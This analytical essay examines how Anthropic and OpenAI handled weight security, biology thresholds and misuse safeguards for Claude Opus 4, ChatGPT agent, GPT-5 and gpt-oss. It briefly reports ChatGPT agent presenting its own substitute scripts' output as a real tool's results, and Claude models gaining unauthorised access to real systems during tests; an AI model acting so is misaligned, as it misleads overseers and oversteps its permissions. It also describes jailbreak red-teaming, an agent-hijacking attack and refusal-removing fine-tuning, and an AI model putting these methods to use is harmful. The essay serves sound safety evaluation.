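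Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the kinds of harm that ASL-3 addresses. For biological weapons, it considered a universal jailbreak a more likely danger than theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model does not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to a second threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that threshold is a model sabotaging work inside the company, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

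Critics disputed the size of the change and the reasoning behind it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many employees can request access, and the policy does not define a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers every way of working with a model except through a tightly restricted interface, it could apply to a large share of the technical staff.

The exclusion may also weaken protection against attackers who remain in scope. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a group that hijacks a sophisticated insider's account gains that person's access. Anthropic still has to stop the group, and two-party control helps because the hijacker needs the physical key and a colleague's approval. But a company that does not have to stop the insider may have less reason to find the weaknesses that a hijacker would use.

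Anthropic's argument about biological weapons is reasonable as a claim about likelihood, but a single employee could publish the weights and give many people the unguarded model. Someone might also steal the model for commercial reasons and lose control of the copy. The critics were more worried about the research threshold. ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, and by then the model could be valuable enough to attract much more capable thieves.

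The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had been complying with the earlier wording. If it concluded before 14 May that it could not show Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, and its controls could not stop an employee with access, it would have needed interim measures to comply. If it was still upgrading voluntarily, the requirement had not yet taken effect. The announcement, the policy and the change log give neither the date of any such conclusion nor the strength of the insider controls at the time, so the suspicion that Anthropic was not complying is reasonable but unproven.

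### Weights on other companies' machines

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, which led to a second dispute over the word "insider". In November 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that copies of the weights therefore sit in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. The ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at a host ordered such a team to take the weights, the team could get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines, and protecting a computer's memory from someone with that access is extremely difficult.

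Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. The report on the protections says partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and defences against insiders. Habryka asked whether these controls would protect against a host's own executives. Clinton answered that the May update dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the policy. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise said that the policy did not cover this kind of theft.

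Their answer works only if "insider" includes people employed by the hosts. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported this reading, though he allowed that the reading might be his own. Habryka had assumed that the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy's test is access to systems that process the weights, which is a much wider category.

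Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers and attaches the definition of insiders to those words, while a separate criterion deals with partners' environments. On the present danger, however, Anthropic has the stronger argument. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little to gain from stealing a model that could help a novice make weapons, and a lot to lose if caught. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of them would consider such a theft worthwhile within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised more in the policy than it was doing, though he did not think its choice especially reckless. Karnofsky said he would press for clarification or revision in the next version.

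### What outsiders can check

The deployment safeguards that came with ASL-3 are easier for outsiders to test. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that, at launch, covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and acceptable requests. Slower monitoring after the fact is meant to catch what the classifiers miss. The company also continued to reward reports of universal jailbreaks and arranged to watch public forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. It aims to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. Vetted organisations doing legitimate work can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

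Anyone with an account can try to get past the classifiers and see whether they succeed. Testing the weight security without permission would be a crime, and a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders depend on documents. They can compare versions of the standard and date the changes, which is how critics caught the insider revision, but they can't see the outbound limit, the list of people who may request access, the number of exceptions or the results of simulated attacks.

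Anthropic holds four certifications that required outside audits. SOC 2 Type 2 is an accountant's report on whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI, and CSA STAR Level 2 covers cloud security. They are good evidence that Anthropic has a functioning security programme. But their criteria are general, and a company can hold all four without showing that it could stop an organised crime group from stealing a 2-terabyte file.

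For each required standard, the policy requires Anthropic to write an internal Safeguards Report making the case that the measures are sufficient, and to approve the measures again at least once a year. Anthropic also promises to publish summaries and to notify the US government when a model requires more than ASL-2. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Because this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote and approved a Safeguards Report without testing whether the report was right.

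Later evidence has come mainly from Anthropic. Explaining its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible". Its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, rated the risk that the company's models would help small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", citing the controls against weight theft as one reason. The appendix on weight security takes up about two of the report's more than 100 pages.

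Outside readers found weaknesses in a second report, published in August 2026. A commentary by a security blogger, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted an admission that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. This gap seems to concern how people use models inside the company, so it bears more on the threat from insiders than from criminals breaking in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap in deployment safeguards, where contractors had used models without the biological classifiers.

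Anthropic also had a different kind of security failure that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards during tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given them internet access. Nobody stole weights, so the incidents are not evidence that the ASL-3 controls failed, but they show how a partner's mistake can defeat a restriction Anthropic believed was in place.

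On 29 April 2026, Anthropic made a stronger check possible by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported after the August report that the Trust had not yet requested a review.

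## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: OpenAI's first model treated as High in biology

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. The company acknowledged that its tests could not definitively predict misuse and relied on assumptions that are hard to check. It still wanted protections in place, because it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong they should be. It had already applied early versions of these protections to several models, including o3, the reasoning model it released in April, although it classed o3 as below High.

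Twenty-nine days later, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. The agent could browse the web, run code and work through multi-step tasks on its own virtual computer. It combined two earlier OpenAI products, a research tool called deep research and a web-browsing tool called Operator.

### The decision and the argument from cumulative gains

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the associated safeguards, on the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group. It did so without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

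Taken alone, this phrase is weaker than Anthropic's statement that it could not rule the capability out for Opus 4. OpenAI said it had not firmly established that the model had the capability, which was equally true of every earlier model it had classed as below High. It acted because its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and ChatGPT agent was a little better. The company believed that several recent gains, each of which might look minor, could together move a model across the threshold.

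Counting the gains together avoids the "frog-boiling effect" that Anthropic had described. But OpenAI did not say how large the total gain had to be, or why it treated ChatGPT agent as High but not o3, whose status it had not explained. Its Preparedness Framework provides for "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The card compares the models with human experts but gives no indicative thresholds, so outsiders cannot work through the decision.

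### What the capability tests found

The comparisons with experts put OpenAI's models in an awkward middle position.

| Test | Human baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (108 open-ended questions) | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models tested, but below both baselines |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Every model scored above the first baseline, and none above the second |
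| Virology troubleshooting with images (350 questions) | Average human 40% | Every model scored above the baseline, and ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models |

For the protocol test, OpenAI collected answers from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Every model beat about four in five of the experts on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. Exceeding the virology baseline can't have been why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, because the much older GPT-4o also exceeded it and OpenAI had never treated GPT-4o as High.

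Web access made the scores harder to interpret because a model that can search may inflate its score by finding an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI had earlier reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median expert. OpenAI lowered that figure after removing more contaminated results, and no model remained above the median.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had also helped Anthropic, gave the clearest account of what was new. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of the agent and found it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better at gathering and analysing several sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. An agent no better than o3 would have scored 4 or more about one time in twenty. SecureBio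 had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that suited the agent's strengths, so the result is evidence that the agent was better at literature research, not at biology generally. On 15 hard virology questions chosen without that emphasis on searching, the agent failed just as o3 did.

The agent did almost perfectly on a DNA design task. It only partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen despite existing controls, but it got past an error that usually stopped earlier models. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own. The product apparently changed during SecureBio's testing, and the agent began answering in about 15 seconds instead of researching at length. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's, so those scores probably understate what it could do.

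OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Its answers to questions about knowledge and protocols approached those of a specialist. It did worse when carrying out tasks with tools, partly because of technical faults.

The experts expected the model to be most helpful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The reviews are therefore better evidence that the model helps people somewhat above the novice level in OpenAI's threshold than that it helps novices. Still, the experts thought a resourceful, persistent novice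 could be a real threat, and a few hours of testing cannot show how far such a person would get.

Because much of the gain came from research with tools, someone who stole only the weights would have to supply a browser and a way to run code. Ordinary software provides both, so this would be more an inconvenience than a barrier to a competent thief.

### The novice quiz

OpenAI ran one experiment with novices, using the product with its safeguards on. It hired contractors through a vendor, choosing people with backgrounds in science, engineering or mathematics but not biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they could also use the agent.

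Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers. The group sizes suggest that people took the quiz on one topic without the agent and the quiz on the other with it.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference, with 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) | 0.95 |
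| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) | 0.99 |

The margins in the second and third columns are OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals. The ranges for the difference combine these margins, assuming the groups are independent. For example, the combined margin for abrin is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or 9.0 points.

OpenAI expressed the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It designed the study to detect a d of 0.6, which it called a large effect, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published margins imply standard deviations of about 23 points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so a d of 0.6 would be a gain of about 14 points for abrin and 16 for anthrax. The observed d was about 0.25 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

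The company then tested whether the effect was significantly greater than 0.6 and found that it was not for either quiz. That result alone proves little, because the test would come out non-significant 95% of the time even if the true effect were exactly 0.6.

The size of the p-values is more informative. The p-value of 0.95 for the abrin quiz means that, if the true effect were 0.6, only about 5% of such studies would find an effect as small as this one did. For anthrax, only about 1% would. The results are therefore good evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz and borderline evidence against one on the abrin quiz, but they do not show that the agent gave no help. The abrin data are quite consistent with a gain of 10 points, and OpenAI did not explain why a gain of that size would be harmless.

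Participants used a pre-deployment version of the ordinary product, so the quizzes tested the agent with its safeguards in place. If the agent refused a question or a monitor blocked the answer, the participant got little help, however much the underlying model knew. Nobody took the quizzes with a helpful-only version, so the small effect could mean that the safeguards withheld dangerous help, or that an hour with any version of the agent would not have raised scores much. The result is therefore not evidence against treating the model as High, and it doesn't show what a thief could do with the weights after removing the refusals.

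OpenAI first described the quiz as an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance". Later in the card it relied on the quiz more heavily, citing the result as a reason to think there was a low risk of someone collecting dangerous information piece by piece over several sessions. But participants had only an hour, while OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would question the model for weeks or months. In its April framework, OpenAI had also described rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model as a "flawed" way to establish whether safeguards work. The quiz is a version of that approach with human participants, though OpenAI also tested the individual layers of its defences.

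### The account of misuse safeguards

OpenAI described those layers at length. It had trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. A fast classifier checked all traffic for biological content and passed anything relevant to a second monitor, a reasoning model that determined whether the user could see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for accounts to ban. A bug bounty programme invited selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks.

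OpenAI published test results for the main layers. On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, the trained model responded safely 87.9% of the time without the monitors. On a different set of hard examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both. But attackers look for a single technique that defeats both, so the figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher.

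Sixteen specialists tested this more directly by red-teaming the agent. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many fell into each group. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities. It warned that relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure, but it judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models.

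The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing. The testers had advantages over ordinary attackers, including access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. In September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary user banned.

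### Two paragraphs on weight security

OpenAI's framework applies the High security controls during development, which makes sense because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Deciding at launch to treat a model as High is therefore late for security, unless the company has already been guarding it at that level.

OpenAI gave the subject two short paragraphs in the card. In the first, it listed access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, limits on outbound data, tools built to detect the theft of high-risk weights, and teams for incident response, threat intelligence and insider risk. In the second, a single sentence, it said that its security investments grow with its models' capabilities. OpenAI did not state in either paragraph that it met the High security standard.

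OpenAI's broader statements do not make clear whether its safeguards included weight security. It said it was implementing "safeguards consistent with High capability models", and that the Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient. It also mentioned "additional security controls" against theft of a helpful-only version, but gave no details. That version would be especially useful to a thief because it has no refusals to remove. OpenAI's list of the risks that remained after all its safeguards included undiscovered jailbreaks, unclear policy boundaries, information leaking in small pieces, text briefly visible before a block, and misuse by vetted customers, but not theft of the weights.

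The first paragraph closely follows the wording of the June announcement, in which OpenAI described its general approach to protecting weights while it still classed its models as below High. Readers therefore can't tell whether the July decision changed that protection. OpenAI may already have been guarding all its leading models to the High standard, or it may have added controls and kept them confidential. Anthropic, by contrast, had said that it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 and had described several of them.

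Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of defences would help an attacker plan. But a statement that the company had met its own standard would reveal almost nothing to one. The framework also requires OpenAI to publish summaries of findings from internal and independent security audits, but only "periodically", so omitting one from this card did not break the rule.

After ChatGPT agent's release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in it. The center combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. Together, these could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in a customer's session and impersonate that customer on websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws threatened customers' accounts and data, so they are not evidence about how well OpenAI protected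 the weights.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism and NTI's praise

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, thought OpenAI was right to treat the model as possibly dangerous. He pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) that OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. Previously, the company could say that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. He found the misuse safeguards moderately robust but doubted that bans would stop people who could open several accounts.

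His main complaint about security was that OpenAI did not say whether it met the High standard. He thought the company probably believed it did, but he called its published statement on security "vacuous". A clearer claim would have helped only a little, he thought, because the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly prove such a claim false. He worried more about other threats, including theft of the weights, than about misuse through the developer's own service. Even so, he rated the company's work on this release as similar in quality to that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and better than any other developer's.

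The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a much warmer assessment, Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence, and for its detailed system card and extensive outside red-teaming. She left several questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for less restricted access, and how quickly it could detect a malicious user. Her assessment covers misuse through the product and does not discuss theft of the weights, so it is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism. She and Stein-Perlman agree that OpenAI was right to act before it had proof.

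OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism about security. Nolan (2025) had quoted two staff members defending the decision in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, a Fortune article published the day after the launch. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, repeated that the evidence was not definitive and listed the safeguards, all of which concerned use of the product. Boaz Barak, of the technical staff, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. He argued that materials are easier to obtain for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said an "unmitigated" ChatGPT agent could narrow that gap in knowledge. A thief could obtain roughly such a model by stealing the weights and removing the refusals.

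## GPT-5 and gpt-oss, August 2025: one model kept closed, one released openly

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Two days later it launched GPT-5 through its own service and treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology. OpenAI compared both releases with o3, which it had released in April and classed as below High. On biology tests, GPT-5's reasoning model did about as well as o3, while the stronger gpt-oss model did slightly worse or about as well, depending on who ran the tests.

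### The decision on gpt-5-thinking

GPT-5 is a group of models behind one interface. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a router sends harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking in almost the same words OpenAI had used about ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI again lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, and it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

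OpenAI then added a reason it had not given for ChatGPT agent. It described gpt-5-thinking as still "on the cusp" of High and said it was applying the protections "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". A company that expected to replace its current model with a stronger one could act on that reason even if it were fairly sure the current model was safe. Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it decided to launch its next model under ASL-3 before knowing whether the model needed that standard. But OpenAI's uncertainty about gpt-5-thinking probably mattered too, because a model on the cusp is not clearly below the threshold.

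OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology. ChatGPT agent remained the best model on the protocol test, and o3 on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI also introduced a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, then wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake and the failed result. Because the procedures are not available online, a model cannot look up the answers. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, but only one percentage point above o3.

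SecureBio ran five sets of questions ten times each and found the same pattern.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | – | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
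| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% | – |

The published standard deviations make it possible to check whether the gaps between the ordinary versions are larger than the variation between runs. For the Human Pathogen test, they are 3.2 and 2.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 2.1²) ÷ √10, or about 1.2 points. The gap of 4.6 points is nearly four times that, so o3 was better on those questions. By the same calculation, gpt-5-thinking was probably better on World Class Biology, where the gap is 3.5 points and the standard error 1.4. On the other three tests, the differences could easily be chance. SecureBio also questioned helpful-only versions of both models by hand and found them broadly similar. (xAI's Grok 4 scored in the same range on most of the tests.)

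The helpful-only versions often did worse than the ordinary ones. On the Human Pathogen test, the helpful-only version scored about 11 points lower for gpt-5-thinking and about 12 points lower for o3. The ordinary versions rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise scores, and the extra training may have reduced the models' knowledge somewhat. The versions also came from different dates, which could explain part of the gap. These scores suggest that tests of helpful-only versions can understate what a thief could do with stolen weights.

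### Why OpenAI had not treated o3 as High

In April, the Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach High in any category, so OpenAI's framework did not require a report on its safeguards. But OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". Four months later, it used the same phrase for gpt-5-thinking but treated that model as High.

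OpenAI does not appear to have explained the difference directly. It had argued for ChatGPT agent that small gains can add up to a dangerous total, but this doesn't fit gpt-5-thinking well, since it had hardly improved on o3 in biology. OpenAI seems instead to have decided in advance that the protections would begin with the new generation, and kept to that plan when the biology scores stayed flat. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, and the GPT-5 card lists gpt-5-thinking as o3's successor.

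This is a reasonable way to take precautions, because a company that waits for a particular score may find that its next model far exceeds it before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI had also already given o3 early versions of the protections, so the practical difference between the models was smaller than the difference in their labels. But if the label depends on a model's generation, outsiders can't infer much about danger from it. They can't conclude from "treated as High" that gpt-5-thinking was more dangerous than o3, or from "below High" that o3 was clearly safe.

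OpenAI kept the protections for later models. In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it wrote that it was "treating this launch as High" in biology and chemistry, as it had for GPT-5.5.

### What the protections covered

OpenAI's two-stage biological monitoring covers all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-pro (the same model running several lines of reasoning in parallel) and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. When describing these safeguards, OpenAI does not mention the fast models or gpt-5-thinking-nano, its smallest reasoning model, which it sells to developers. Presumably it considered these models too weak in biology to need monitoring.

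GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A malicious user might then be a customer of one of these companies, so OpenAI gave developers a way to label their end users and reserved the right to cut off developers who would not use it after repeated harmful requests.

Nineteen biologists with doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through the API and reported 46 possible ones. OpenAI judged that 3 of these contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all 3. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was still patching at launch.

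The paragraph on weight security largely repeats the one for ChatGPT agent. It refers to the weights behind "the GPT-5 models", so it seems to include the fast models. OpenAI again left theft out of its list of remaining risks and did not state that it met its High security standard.

METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested gpt-5-thinking before launch for risks from autonomous behaviour. It noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because some of those risks, such as weight theft and use inside the company, arise before launch. The same is true of biological risk from stolen weights.

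### Why an open release needs a rule-out

OpenAI's framework forbids it to deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a closed model, the company can meet this condition with monitors, bans and security controls. It can therefore release the model without determining whether it is dangerous, while protecting it as if it were.

An open-weight release takes away almost all of those protections, because anyone can download what a thief would otherwise have to steal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at about 61 gibibytes, small enough for a single high-end graphics processor. The remaining safeguards are those OpenAI built into the weights. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the model to get around its refusals, after which the company could not add safeguards or revoke access.

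Treating gpt-oss as High capability would therefore have meant not publishing it. A developer that wants to be as cautious as OpenAI was about GPT-5 can publish a model's weights only if it can rule out High capability.

A rule-out for published weights also has to last longer. Anthropic's policy is to forecast how far a model's scores will rise before the next full round of tests, when the company can strengthen its protections. Nobody can strengthen the protections on published weights, so the safety case has to allow for every improvement in retraining and tools for as long as people keep copies. OpenAI protected gpt-5-thinking mainly to be ready for future updates. That reason applies more strongly to gpt-oss, because other people can update it and OpenAI cannot respond by switching on safeguards.

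The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability", which leaves the standard of proof unclear. Two days later, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High despite lacking good evidence that it had High capability. The two decisions are consistent only if OpenAI had positive evidence that gpt-oss-120b was below the threshold, and did not merely lack good evidence of High capability.

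### The worst-case study

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, pointed out that these refusal rates describe only the model as released, which an attacker could modify. They set out to estimate the highest level of dangerous ability someone could reach with gpt-oss-120b.

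OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and trained them to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in computer hacking. It did not release these versions. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the novice in OpenAI's threshold, so the test is demanding. It also gives more useful evidence than an ordinary capability test, which gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

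The researchers asked whether the biology version was as capable as o3, and whether gpt-oss was more capable than existing open-weight models. In OpenAI's own tests, the biology version scored one point higher than a helpful-only o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three benchmarks. It did well on written questions about biological threats but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at a question did not help.

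SecureBio's test results were less reassuring. The biology version performed about as well as o3 on average across four sets of questions. In the model card, OpenAI reported that SecureBio had found the model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both can be true, because SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks and questioned it by hand. But the study's summary says only that the retrained model "underperforms" o3, which is true of OpenAI's tests but not of SecureBio's average.

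The hacking version came within three points of o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods before it finished the study. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in protocols, created TroubleshootingBench and reran o3 on the protocol test with stricter controls on what the model could look up.

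METR (2025) published its own account of the review in October. The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if its staff could carry them out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the study, but it said its conclusions did not change.

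METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could check whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, but without the thresholds it could not check whether the results were low enough.

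METR also noted that OpenAI's study, which simulated an attacker, left out another plausible route to harm. A biology company with a larger budget might heavily retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse.

### How firm a benchmark o3 was

The case for release was that the retrained gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High, so gpt-oss is also below High. The first premise is well supported, although the two models were level on SecureBio's average. The second is weaker because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" in the same document in which it classed o3 as below High.

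METR counted o3 as above the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests. It therefore thought the fourth, the protocol test, was especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as High. But the Safety Advisory Group had placed o3 below High in April, when o3's uncorrected score on that test was also just above the median expert's. The group may have required a score above the experts' consensus answers, which o3 did not reach, or suspected that o3 had found some answers online. Outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI has not published the threshold.

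Later evidence made o3's classification somewhat firmer. OpenAI's correction put o3 below the median expert on the protocol test. On TroubleshootingBench, o3 also scored below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Both tests concern troubleshooting, which matters a great deal to novices because they make mistakes in the laboratory and need help finding them. One reviewer recommended dropping the protocol test from the criteria because it captures real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same thing.

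These results make it more likely than not that o3 was below High, though close to the threshold. Because gpt-oss's status is based on o3's, it is subject to the same uncertainty.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5, whose release it could still correct, than with gpt-oss. On SecureBio's questions, o3 scored about the same as gpt-5-thinking and, on average, about the same as the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had applied its GPT-5 rule to gpt-oss, treating a model near the threshold as High, it could not have published the weights. gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and it can't process images, which limits its use for laboratory problems that depend on seeing a result. These differences suggest that gpt-oss was somewhat less dangerous, but they don't show that it was clearly below the threshold.

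### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also argued, without relying on o3, that withholding gpt-oss would prevent little harm if other open-weight models were already about as capable. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). On most biology tests, at least one of the three matched or came close to gpt-oss's score. They had not retrained these three models for dangerous tasks or given them the same tools, so the comparison, if anything, overstates how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that the release might contribute "a small amount" of new biological capability.

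The external evidence for this is more limited. SecureBio tested only DeepSeek's model, which scored about 3 to 5 points below the retrained gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so the finding that they had caught up comes from OpenAI.

Even a sound comparison would not show that gpt-oss falls below the High threshold. OpenAI's framework measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before any of the comparison models existed. The comparison helps show that the release would change little, but not that gpt-oss cannot help a novice make a weapon. Repeating the argument also risks the "frog-boiling effect" that Anthropic had described, because each open release raises the baseline developers use to judge the next. Two of the three comparison models came out while OpenAI was still running its tests, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss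 would not significantly advance the state of the art.

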